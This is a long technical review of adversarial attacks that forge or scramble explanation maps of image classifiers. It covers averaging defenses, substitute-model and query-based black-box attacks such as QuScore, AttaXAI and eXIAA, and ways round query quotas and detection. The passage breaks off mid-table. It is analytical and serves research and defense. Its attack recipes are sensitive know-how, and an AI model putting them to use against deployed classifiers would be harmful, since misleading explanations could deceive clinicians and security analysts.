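These images had a new label and were supposed to keep their old map. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested the opposite case, in which the label stays and the map changes. They used Dombrowski and colleagues' attack on VGG-16 to give one photograph another's map, the target. They prepared the images for guided backpropagation, a variant of the simple gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and then explained them with LRP. For most of 100 images, the LRP map moved much less toward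 the target than the guided backpropagation map did.

An operator can therefore gain some protection by keeping the explanation method secret or choosing one at random for each request. An attack meant only to forge the map largely fails if it does not transfer to the method in use, because the user sees something closer to the original explanation. If the attack was meant to hide a wrong label, a failed transfer may expose it, but the label remains wrong.

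### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen use this weak transfer as a defense. The operator computes several explanations, scales each so that its scores sum to 1, and shows the average. If an attacker replaces one of three explanations and leaves the other two unchanged, the average changes only a third as much as the replaced explanation.

They also show that averaging can make an explanation more accurate. Suppose that a true explanation $\hat{E}$ exists, and that $\bar{E}$ is the average of $J$ explanations $E_j$. Then

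$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

The left side is the squared error of a single method, averaged over the methods. The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the combined explanation is never larger than this average. For example, if two methods give a pixel scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and the true score is 0.6, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. The combined score of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than that average but higher than the better method's error. The equation is about accuracy and doesn't show that the combined explanation is harder to attack.

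Rieger and Hansen tested an attacker who has the weights, knows which explanation methods are averaged and optimizes against the average directly. They averaged the simple gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. They used integrated gradients only for comparison, because it takes about 30 times as much computation. The "gains" in the table measure how much closer the attack brought the map to its target, so 0 would mean it came no closer. The last column comes from a separate attack that tried to remove all relevance from a square in the center of the map.

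| Explanation attacked | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Squared change to image | Relevance left in center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

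The average was harder to forge than any single method, but a gain of 0.54 in correlation is still large, and the second attack removed 86% of the relevance from the center. Rieger and Hansen's claim that the explanation "stays robust" against an attacker with complete knowledge is therefore too strong.

The comparison may also overstate how robust the average is. The attack on it changed the photographs about half as much as the attack on the simple gradient, and about an eighth as much as the one on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take the small change as further evidence of robustness, but the attack ran for 1,500 iterations and could have achieved more with a longer run. A fairer test would let every attack change the image by the same amount and run until it stopped improving.

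Zhang and colleagues proposed using several explanation methods at once but did not test this. They foresaw that an attacker could add a term to the loss for each method. Showing each method's map separately would make an attack harder than averaging them would, because the attacker would have to forge every map, whereas errors in different maps can cancel in an average. But users would then have to interpret disagreements between maps, which also occur without an attack.

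Zhang and colleagues did test another defense, which trains RTS on attacked images and rewards it for producing maps that differ from those of the original images. In their examples, the attack could no longer keep the map unchanged. This defense only works for explanation methods that are trained, so it can't protect the simple gradient or CAM.

### When the attacker has a different network

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the network's weights, arguing that an outsider could train a substitute from the network's outputs, but they didn't test this. In *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) tested an attack with a substitute, though they used a ready-made public network instead of training one.

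Their attacker sees the class probabilities from the target but not its weights or explanations. The attack, QuScore, has two stages. In the first, the attacker runs up to 300 iterations of a joint attack on the substitute, much like that of Zhang and colleagues but with the changes confined to edges in the relevant part of the image. This produces five altered images and takes no queries. In the second stage, the attacker submits the five images to the target. If none of them gets a wrong label, a genetic algorithm takes over:

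1. Pick two of the images at random and compare how strongly each pushes the target away from the correct label.
2. Build a new image that takes each pixel change from the better one with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the worse one.
3. Reverse a few of the changes at random.
4. Submit the new image, and if the label is still correct, put it in the place of the worse one and repeat.

The attacker used either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169 as the substitute. The targets were Inception-V3, VGG-19 and whichever of those two wasn't the substitute, so the substitute and target always had different architectures. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 and make up to 50,000 queries per image. It produced a wrong label for 95% of ImageNet images on Inception-V3 and for 99% to 100% on the other targets.

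The average number of queries on ImageNet ranged from 158 to 480, depending on the networks and the explanation method, but the median was 5. Testing the five starting images takes five queries, so the search was probably unnecessary for at least half of the images. Some images needed a long search, which raised the average.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also submitted the finished images to a third network, without further search. It mislabeled 69% of them on average, although the rate fell to 48% in one combination. The maps stayed similar to the originals, with an average IoU of 90%.

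Unlike in the white-box attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker doesn't choose which wrong label the target assigns. The target's average confidence in that label was only 41% to 55% on ImageNet, compared with at least 98% in the white-box attack. An operator who sends uncertain predictions to a person for review would catch many of these images.

The evidence about explanations is also indirect. The genetic algorithm uses only the label, so the second stage doesn't optimize the map. On the target networks, the median IoU was above 0.9 for the simple gradient, but the results for CAM varied on VGG-19 and Inception-V3. Abdukhamidov and colleagues don't report how similar the maps would have been after an ordinary transferred attack, so it is hard to tell how much the preparation on the substitute contributed. The attacker also appears to have prepared each image for the same explanation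 method that the target used, so the experiment doesn't combine an unknown network with an unknown method.

Their experiment doesn't show whether the truck attack would transfer. That attack moves the map without changing the label, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured whether an image prepared this way on one network also moves the map on another. A high transfer rate for wrong labels doesn't show that it would, because two networks could make the same mistake about an image while their gradients at individual pixels differ.

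### When the substitute is free

Developers often build an image classifier by fine-tuning a public network, or continuing its training on their own images. An attacker who can identify the public network can download much of what the developer started with. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) built the chest X-ray classifiers in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* this way, from pretrained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks.

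The attacker benefits most if the developer retrains only the last layer, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with their flower classifier. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, that layer has 4,098 parameters (2,048 weights and one constant for each class). The other 23.5 million or so are the same as in the public version.

For CAM, an attacker may not even need the missing weights. The score of a class depends only on each channel's total activation, multiplied by $w_{k,c}$, while the map also depends on where in the grid the activation occurs. For example, a channel with activations of 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and a weight of 0.5, contributes 2 to the score, and the map highlights the left. If the activation moves to the right, the map highlights the right, but the contribution is still 2. The move would leave the contribution unchanged for any other weight too. An attacker could therefore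 try to move the activations on the public network while keeping every channel's total constant, without knowing the developer's last layer. However, small changes to the pixels may not be able to move the activations far enough.

If the developer fine-tunes all the layers, the public network only approximates the deployed one. It is probably a closer approximation than the unrelated architectures in the QuScore experiment, since the two networks share a starting point, but Abdukhamidov and colleagues did not test fine-tuned targets. Ning and colleagues did not try attacks computed on the public versions against their fine-tuned classifiers either.

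### One change for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every image. Ning and colleagues instead train a generator, a neural network that produces a single pattern of pixel changes, to work on as many images as possible. The generator's loss again has one term for the wrong label and one for the distance between the maps before and after. Once the pattern changes labels well enough, training concentrates on the maps.

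The pattern changed 76% to 85% of the labels when added to ImageNet photographs, depending on the network, the generator and the explanation method. The default limit on the pattern's total size corresponds to a typical change of about 5 brightness units per pixel value. On the chest X-rays, the pattern changed 76% to 85% of the diagnoses from pneumonia to normal or from normal to pneumonia.

Control over the maps was weaker. For CAM on DenseNet-121 and ImageNet, the IoU with the original map was 0.63, compared with 0.52 for an older reusable pattern that ignores explanations. For RTS, the figures were up to 0.74 and 0.68. The older pattern thus already preserved much of the map, and joint training improved this moderately.

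A reusable pattern that changes most labels could attract attention, so Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) trained one that affects only a single class, in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. In their example, the network labels a dog with the pattern as a goose but still labels a tractor and a wolf with the same pattern correctly. On average, the pattern changed the label of 74% of the images in the chosen class to the chosen wrong label. In the paper's black-box version, the attacker first trains a student network to imitate the target and then computes the pattern on the student.

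Ning and colleagues' attacker needs the weights, the explanation method and a collection of images only while training the generator. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to previously unseen images without further gradients or queries. Malicious software between a camera and a classifier could do this with one addition per pixel value. Ning and colleagues tested each pattern only on the network for which they had trained it, so an attacker without the weights can't count on the same success rates.

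## Attacks that use only queries

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a good substitute model can still attack a system that returns an explanation map with each prediction. The attacker submits many slightly different versions of an image, sees which of them bring the map closer to a chosen target, and changes the image accordingly. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) present an algorithm that does this, called AttaXAI, in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. To their knowledge, it was the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers.

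### Finding a direction without a gradient

AttaXAI uses an evolution strategy, a search method that draws random candidates, scores them, and shifts the next round of candidates toward the better ones. Earlier attacks on predictions used related searches. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes one, GenAttack, which evolves a population of image changes with a limited number of queries.

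In AttaXAI, one round works as follows:

1. Draw $\lambda$ variants $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$ of the current image $\hat{x}$ by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Submit each variant and compute a loss $\mathcal{L}(z_k)$ from what the system returns. The loss is low if the map is close to the target.
3. Average the noise patterns, weighting each one by its loss.
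4. Move $\hat{x}$ a little in the opposite direction of this average.

The average in step 3 estimates a gradient. Let $J(\hat{x})$ be the expected loss of a random variant and $\pi(z|\hat{x})$ the probability density of drawing the variant $z$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J(\hat{x}) = \int \mathcal{L}(z)\,\nabla\pi(z|\hat{x})\,dz = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z|\hat{x})\bigr]$$

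For Gaussian noise, $\nabla\log\pi(z|\hat{x})$ equals $(z-\hat{x})/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\nabla J(\hat{x}) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k-\hat{x})$$

The attacker knows every term on the right side, because the losses come from the system's answers and the attacker chose the noise. For example, if the loss is $\mathcal{L}(x) = x^2$, with $\hat{x} = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two variants 3.1 and 2.9 have losses of 9.61 and 8.41. The estimate is then (9.61 × 0.1 − 8.41 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.01) = 6, which is the true slope at $\hat{x}$.

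This method also works despite the jumps in a ReLU network's simple gradient. The expected loss $J$ is still smooth, because slightly shifting $\hat{x}$ changes the share of variants that land on each side of a jump. The attacker therefore doesn't have to replace the activations with softplus.

The method's weakness is that it needs many samples. Two were enough for one variable, but a 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, and most of any random noise pattern is irrelevant to the loss. If the loss is roughly linear over the range of the noise, and the attacker subtracts the loss's constant part, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+d)}$ for $\lambda$ samples and $d$ pixel values. With 100 samples, the cosine is 0.026, so a step along the estimate lowers the loss only 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.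 Even if the attacker used 50,000 queries for a single estimate, the cosine would be only 0.5. For the 32×32 images of CIFAR-100, which have 3,072 values, 100 samples give a cosine of 0.18.

### The loss and the missing third term

AttaXAI's loss has the same two parts as that of Dombrowski and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|I(x_{adv}) - r_t\| + \beta\,\|f(x_{adv}) - f(x)\|$$

The first term again pulls the map toward the target $r_t$, and the second keeps the network's outputs close to their original values. The pseudocode squares both distances. On ImageNet, Tamam and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10¹¹ and $\beta$ to 10⁶, because the errors in the map are numerically tiny.

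The altered image is also meant to stay close to the original, but the loss has no term for this, and the algorithm doesn't limit how much a pixel can change. The image stays similar only because the search starts from the original and takes small steps, so a longer search can move it further away.

### What 50,000 queries buy

Tamam and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MobileNet on CIFAR-100, and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. In each of these four settings, they attacked five explanation methods: the simple gradient, gradient × input (which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value), guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. They ran each attack on 100 random pairs of images. One image in each pair supplied the target map, and the algorithm altered the other, using up to 50,000 queries.

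The experiments covered 2,000 image pairs, with a total budget of 100 million queries. Tamam and colleagues ran the queries on pretrained networks with Captum, a software library that computes explanations, so no operator could limit or charge for them.

The label stayed the same in every case. The table gives the average errors for VGG16 on ImageNet. All three are squared errors, and lower is better for the attacker.

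| Queries | Distance from target map (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Change to image | Change to output (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.017 | 7.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.0 | 0.022 | 6.2 |
| 40,000 | 8.3 | 0.027 | 5.4 |
| 50,000 | 7.9 | 0.033 | 5.6 |

Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the error in the map fell by about a third, while the change to the image more than tripled. The last 10,000 queries reduced the error by only 5% but increased the change to the image by 22%. The other three pairs show the same pattern, with the error in the map falling by 25% to 29%. (For Inception-v3, the reported change to the image drops from 0.027 to 0.00000033 in the last step, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.033.) Tamam and colleagues note that many runs reached a plateau after about 25,000 queries, so an attacker could often stop halfway.

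How visible the changes are depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper's table doesn't give. A squared error of 0.033 means a typical change of 0.18 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is 46 of 255 brightness units, which would be easy to see. If Tamam and colleagues measured the change after the usual rescaling for ImageNet networks, which divides by about 0.225, it is about 10 units. The second reading fits better with their description of the altered example images as virtually identical to the originals. But even 10 units is more than the limit of 8 in the attack that moved the relevance from the truck to the cloud. After 10,000 queries, the typical change would have been about 6 units.

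### Why a tiny error may not mean a good forgery

An error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ may not mean that a map closely matches the target, because the size of the error depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores in a map add up to 1, as in the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, the average score across 50,176 pixels is 0.00002. The typical error at a pixel would be the square root of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.000028, which is larger than the average score.

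A useful baseline is a flat gray map, which gives every pixel the same score and looks nothing like the target. Its squared error is the variance of the target's scores. If their standard deviation equaled their average, that error would be 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, about half of AttaXAI's average error. Tamam and colleagues also report errors of around 10⁻¹⁰ in most settings for every method except guided backpropagation, and a forgery that close would clearly beat the gray map. The average over all methods doesn't separate forgeries that beat the gray map from those that don't, and the table omits the unaltered image's error, which would show how much the maps had to change.

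Tamam and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't necessarily make an attack more "convincing", and they list a better measure of success among the open questions. Any such measure would probably have to involve people. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) argues that the right strategy for deceiving a user depends on the task, the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation. A radiologist who sees the correct diagnosis with a map that highlights the wrong organ may well conclude that the software is faulty, even if the map closely matches the attacker's target.

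The ranking of explanation methods calls for the same caution. Tamam and colleagues conclude that the simple gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. The simple gradient had the smallest errors throughout, but on Inception-v3 guided backpropagation was about as easy to attack. Comparing squared errors between methods is also questionable, because a method that concentrates its scores on a few pixels will produce larger errors than one that spreads them out.

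### What the system has to return

AttaXAI does not require access to the model's weights, architecture or training data. The attacker also does not need to know which explanation method the operator uses, because the search works with whatever map the system returns. By contrast, attacks prepared on the attacker's own computer lose most of their effect if the attacker guesses the wrong method. The attacker can get a target map by submitting a second image and keeping the map returned for it.

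The system must return the probabilities for all classes and the full explanation map as numbers on every query. Many systems return less. If a service gave only the label and the map, the attacker could still run the search and reject variants that change the label, but would no longer notice small changes in the probabilities. A map returned as a colored picture would lose some of the small differences between variants that the estimate relies on. Tamam and colleagues tested neither case.

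If a service returns probabilities but no explanation map, the attacker can't compute the first term of the loss. LIME and one version of SHAP are partial exceptions, because anyone who can query the model can compute these explanations without the operator's help. But each explanation takes many queries. If one LIME explanation needed 1,000 queries, scoring 50,000 variants would take 50 million.

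Tamam and colleagues consider their assumption realistic because real applications already include explanations, but whether outsiders can get these in numerical form depends on the service. The researchers call an attack that doesn't use the model's feedback "fully black-box", and suggest that preparing the image on another network might make one possible.

### From queries to days

50,000 queries take about 14 hours at one query a second, or 500 days with a limit of 100 queries a day. Stopping at 10,000 queries reduces this to just under three hours or 100 days. These figures are for one image, and the result can't be reused, so forging the explanations of 20 images at 50,000 queries each takes a million queries.

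Slow responses aren't much of an obstacle, because the variants in a round are independent and the attacker can submit them all at once. A daily quota is harder to get around. Ten accounts would reduce the 500 days to 50, but opening them may cost money or require identification. *XSub* (2024), which uses explanations to attack a model's predictions, treats the number of queries as a measure of both cost and stealth, since a service may charge for each query and its operator may become suspicious of a user who sends too many. At a tenth of a cent per query, 50,000 queries would cost $50, which alone would deter few attackers from a valuable target.

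Detection could be a bigger problem for the attacker. The attack sends thousands of copies of the same picture that differ only by faint noise, which is unusual for a customer, and an operator who compares new queries with earlier ones could notice. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of black-box attacks, cites a defense against query-based attacks called Blacklight, but also a paper whose title describes defenses that store past queries as "not yet secure". Tamam and colleagues didn't test AttaXAI against such a defense.

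AttaXAI's 50,000 queries are about 33 times the 1,500 iterations that Dombrowski and colleagues, who also copied a complete map, needed for most methods on VGG-16. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 gradient steps, but their attacks only had to move relevance away from its original place or into a region. A white-box step also requires a second derivative of the network, while a query requires only a prediction and an explanation. Yet 50,000 queries is few for an attack without access to the weights, since an attacker who changed one pixel value at a time would use more than that on a single step.

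### An earlier attack on security data

Two years before AttaXAI, *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) presented a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations. Kuppa and Le-Khac used three security datasets instead of photographs, and aimed to mislead either the explanation alone or both the classifier and the explanation. An analyst might use such an explanation to decide whether a program flagged by the classifier is really malware.

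In the attack that Mia and Pritom (2025) describe in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, the attacker first uses a small dataset to estimate how typical inputs and their explanations are distributed. The attacker then searches for a small change to an input that moves its explanation toward a target distribution while keeping the input realistic and, for the second goal, the prediction the same.

"Black-box" here means that the attacker doesn't know the inside of the model, but the first stage still requires realistic data and explanations for that data. Mia and Pritom define an attacker who has the training data but not the model as "grey-box". The small dataset need not come from the training data, but it has to resemble it. Public collections might be enough for malware or phishing sites, but an outsider would have more trouble getting data that resembles a bank's customer records.

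The attack was also difficult to reproduce. Kuppa and Le-Khac had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on 1,000 malware samples for attacks on the explanation alone. They had published no code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the main steps and tried 50 samples from each of four other datasets. Mia and Pritom counted an attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came close enough to the target. The attack succeeded on 4 of the 50 samples (8%) from a dataset of fraudulent shopping websites and on none from the phishing, malware and network-intrusion datasets. Each run of 50 samples took between 1.87 and 22.13 hours, or up to about 27 minutes per sample.

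Even the successful attack that Mia and Pritom show in detail is unimpressive. The rank correlation between the features before and after the attack was 0.975, so their order hardly changed. The attack also changed the length of a domain name to a fractional value, but a real name must have a whole number of characters. Pixel values must be whole numbers too, but rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels matters far less than rounding the length of a name.

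These results are a reason not to rely on the 97.5%, though they don't refute the original ones, because the data and the model were different and the reconstruction may have missed something. Mia and Pritom had similar trouble with a 2022 attack on SHAP that improves its inputs with a simple genetic algorithm. The rank correlation never fell below 0.92, and some of the altered values were far outside the normal range. However, they may have allowed too few iterations for their neural networks: 20, compared with 500 for simpler models.

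Tabular data might resist these attacks because it has few values to change. A tiny change to each of an image's 150,528 pixel values can add up to a large effect, but the malware dataset had only 28 numerical features. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rebuilt attack succeeded only on the shopping website data, which had just three numerical features.

### Searching with fewer numbers

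The most direct way to save queries is to search over fewer numbers than there are pixel values. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025) places semi-transparent colored circles on the image and improves them with an evolutionary strategy. Each circle takes about seven numbers (two for position, one for radius, three for color and one for opacity), so 100 circles would take about 700. By the earlier formula, 100 samples would then give an estimate with a cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.026 for a search over all pixel values. However, the attacker can only make changes that circles can form, and the best of these may be less effective or easier to see.

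Williams and colleagues also argue that pixel-level attacks struggle with coarser explanations such as LIME and Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that uses gradients to weight the channels. This is plausible because each cell of a coarse map depends on a large patch of the image, and independent changes to single pixels in that patch tend to cancel out. A circle changes a whole patch in the same direction. Williams and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier methods on medical and natural images.

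Other attacks that need few queries have an easier goal. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that QuScore, the attack that starts from a substitute model, uses an average of 150 queries across ImageNet and CIFAR, but its search only has to change the label, not steer the explanation toward a chosen map. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* describes an attack that needs even less feedback, only the system's decisions, but its goal is also to change the label.

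*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) presents a targeted attack on explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack preserves the prediction and works across several architectures and explanation methods, but it assumes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has some knowledge of the system. Pesce and colleagues keep the black-box setting and compute the entire change in a single step, without a search, from the predictions and explanations that the system returns.

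## A single-step attack that uses the explanations themselves

Pesce and colleagues call their attack eXIAA. The attacker mixes a faint copy of some pixels from a second picture, the attack image, into the original. To choose those pixels, the attacker requests the system's explanation of the attack image.

### Mixing in pixels from another image

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and gives "cat" the second-highest probability. The attack then works as follows:

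1. Submit the original image $x$ and note the runner-up class, here "cat".
2. Submit a collection of cat pictures and keep the one that the network most confidently labels "cat". This is the attack image $\bar{x}$.
3. Get the system's explanation of $\bar{x}$ and find the values with the highest positive relevance scores. Call the set of their positions $\mathcal{I}_k$.
4. Blend the two images at those positions and leave the rest of the original alone.

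With $\alpha$ as the weight of the attack image, the blend is

$$\hat{x}_i = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{I}_k\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if a value is 200 in the original and 50 in the attack image, $\alpha = 0.03$ gives 0.97 × 200 + 0.03 × 50 = 195.5. The largest possible change at this $\alpha$ is 3% of 255, or 7.65 units, which is close to the limit of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used. Most changes are much smaller. If both values were drawn evenly from 0 to 255, they would differ by 85 on average, and the average change would be about 2.6 units. A difference of 16 or less has no effect because the file rounds brightness to whole numbers.

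The attack also changes only some of the image's values. Each color pixel has three, and eXIAA selects them separately, so it may change a pixel's red value but not its blue. Simple-gradient scores are never negative, so the top 10% is about 15,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image. Integrated gradients also produces negative scores, which the attack ignores, so the top 10% covers fewer values.

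Pesce and colleagues choose the runner-up class because the network comes closest to confusing it with the right answer, and a confident example because confident predictions tend to come with strong explanations. A test on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, supported both choices. Attack images from the runner-up class always changed the explanation at least as much as images from the other classes on average, and the five most confident images worked better than those ranked 95th to 100th. The researchers did not compare all the classes on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computing.

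This is still a rule of thumb. Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate how changing each pixel would change the explanation, and has to hope that the blend switches some of the network's units on or off.

### Results against random noise

Pesce and colleagues tested two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B16. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and processes them together. They attacked the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs to approximate SHAP values. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and the share of positive features from 1% to 80%, and used three attack images for each original.

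For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the original images. The noise appears, from its effects, to get stronger as $\alpha$ and the share of features rise. The table gives the average change in the explanation for the top 10% of features, as a percentage of the original explanation's size. The numbers in parentheses are the average absolute changes in the network's confidence in its original label, in percentage points. The last column, taken from the same results, gives the strongest noise at the top 10% setting that changed the confidence no more than eXIAA did.

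| Network and explanation | eXIAA, α = 0.03 | Noise, α = 0.03 | Noise with similar effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, simple gradient | 48.9% (1.09) | 40.1% (0.43) | 52.2% (0.93) |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 40.7% (1.04) | 38.7% (0.43) | 54.2% (0.93) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% (1.06) | 35.4% (0.43) | 49.9% (0.93) |
| ViT-B16, simple gradient | 49.8% (0.75) | 23.6% (0.19) | 52.4% (0.75) |
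| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 37.9% (1.13) | 13.1% (0.18) | 45.3% (1.01) |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% (1.08) | 31.5% (0.18) | 84.8% (1.01) |

At the same $\alpha$, eXIAA changed the explanation more than noise did in all six rows. Its lead was only 2 to 9 percentage points on ResNet-18, but on ViT-B16 its effect was at least twice that of noise. Much of this difference between the networks arises because noise had less effect on the transformer. For the simple gradient, eXIAA did about equally well on both. Noise may have less effect on the transformer because independent noise partly cancels within a patch, whereas a blend can pull neighboring pixels in the same direction.

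On ResNet-18, noise often changed the explanation more than eXIAA did at equal $\alpha$ when the attack used a small share of features, although Pesce and colleagues write that eXIAA "significantly outperforms the baseline". With DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed it more at every $\alpha$ for the top 1% and 5% of features. For example, at 1% and $\alpha = 0.03$, noise achieved 15.1% and eXIAA 11.5%. With integrated gradients, noise had the larger effect at every $\alpha$ for the top 1%, and up to $\alpha = 0.09$ for the top 5%. These are only 18 of the 300 combinations, but an attacker who wants to avoid notice would choose a small share of features.

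Equal $\alpha$ is also a doubtful basis for comparison, because the parameter sets the weight of another picture in one case and the strength of random noise in the other. At equal settings, the noise left images more similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, and changed the network's confidence much less.

The last column of the table corrects for one of these differences. Once the noise is strong enough to move the confidence about as much as eXIAA does, it changes the explanation more in every row. This requires an $\alpha$ of 0.06 on ResNet-18 and 0.09 or 0.12 on ViT-B16. Stronger noise is also easier to see, so this doesn't make noise the better attack. Pesce and colleagues argue that eXIAA is harder to detect because it reaches a given change in explanation and prediction with a lower $\alpha$. Deciding between these readings would require comparing the two attacks at equal SSIM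 or, better, at equal visibility to human viewers.

### How much is a 49% change?

The average difference between two unrelated explanations puts these results in context. For maps without negative scores, such as those of the simple gradient, it depends on how the scores are distributed. Two unrelated maps with the same total differ by 100% on average if their scores follow an exponential distribution, and by 83% if they follow the absolute values of a normal distribution. The 48.9% on ResNet-18 is therefore roughly half to three-fifths of the difference between unrelated maps, and noise at the same $\alpha$ produces 40% to 48% of that difference.

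Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP give signed scores, which can differ more than unsigned ones. Two unrelated signed maps would differ by about 141% if the scores were normally distributed and by 150% if they followed the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. The 40.7% difference for integrated gradients on ResNet-18 is less than a third of either figure.

The measure also counts sign changes that a user may not see. If an attack reversed the sign of a fifth of the relevance and changed nothing else, the measure would show a 40% change, but a user whose software displays only the size of each score would see the same picture as before.

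The percentage also doesn't show where the relevance went. A 49% change could mean that the relevance was scrambled locally, as with the random noise of Ghorbani and colleagues, or that it moved from the dog to the background. Measuring how far the center of relevance moved would help distinguish these cases.

eXIAA is an untargeted attack, so the attacker doesn't choose the new explanation. Someone could perhaps pick an attack image whose important pixels lie in a particular region and hope that the relevance moves there, but Pesce and colleagues did not test this. In their example of a clinician who prescribes the wrong treatment, the new map would have to suggest a plausible wrong cause, not merely differ from the original.

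The average change in confidence can also hide changed labels. If an image gets 40% for "dog" and 39% for "cat", moving one percentage point from dog to cat reverses their order. eXIAA mixes in features of the class most likely to replace the original label. The average changes are small at $\alpha = 0.03$, but for ResNet-18 with DeepLIFT SHAP they reach almost 17 percentage points at the strongest setting. The share of images that kept their label would show more directly whether the attack preserves the prediction.

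### What "single step" leaves out

eXIAA is a single-step attack, but it takes more than one query. The attacker needs one to find the runner-up class and one for each candidate attack image. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so ranking a class from that set takes 50 queries, and ranking it from the much larger training set takes about 1,300 for most classes. The explanation of the chosen image may take one more.

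The attacker can reuse this ranking. Finding the most confident of 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 50,000 queries, as many as Tamam and colleagues allowed AttaXAI for a single image. After that, preparing each new image would take one query, to find its runner-up class. The attacker could also skip the ranking and use any clear picture of a cat, so that preparation would take only two queries. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this would weaken the attack, but they don't show by how much on ImageNet.

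The attacker also has to choose $\alpha$ and the share of features. Pesce and colleagues tried 50 combinations with each of the three attack images, producing 150 altered versions of every original. Their averages apply to an attacker who picks one version without looking at the result. An attacker who submitted all 150 and kept the best could expect a larger change, but this would be a small search with feedback rather than a single-step attack.

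Besides queries, the attack requires three things:

- **Probabilities.** The system has to reveal its runner-up class. This takes less than AttaXAI, which uses the probabilities for all classes. If a classifier has only two classes, such as benign and malignant, the runner-up is always the other one, and the attacker needs the probabilities only to rank candidates.
- **An explanation of the attack image.** The attacker uses only the order of the scores, not their exact values. A map shown as a colored picture might therefore be enough, although a picture with one color per pixel wouldn't separate the red, green and blue scores.
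- **Labeled images.** Pictures of cats are free, but an attack on a classifier for a rare disease requires scans of whatever diagnosis comes second.

The attacker doesn't need the explanation of the original image to carry out the attack, which helps if the attacker can see only some of the system's outputs. But without that explanation, the attacker can't tell whether the attack worked.

Pesce and colleagues compared eXIAA only with noise, not with an iterative or query-based attack. Running the 300-step attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on the same ResNet-18, with each value limited to a change of 7.65, would show how much of the achievable change in the explanation eXIAA gets without the weights. Comparing eXIAA with AttaXAI after 50 or 1,300 queries would show whether choosing an attack image is a better use of the queries than a search.

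### The charge against earlier attacks

Pesce and colleagues present eXIAA as the answer to a problem with earlier work. They write that the methods in four earlier papers all rely on requirements such as access to the weights, the ability to change them, and many steps. The four papers are by Ghorbani and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues; Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*; and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

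| Work | Uses the weights | Changes the model | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Yes | No | 300 for maps, 1 for influence functions |
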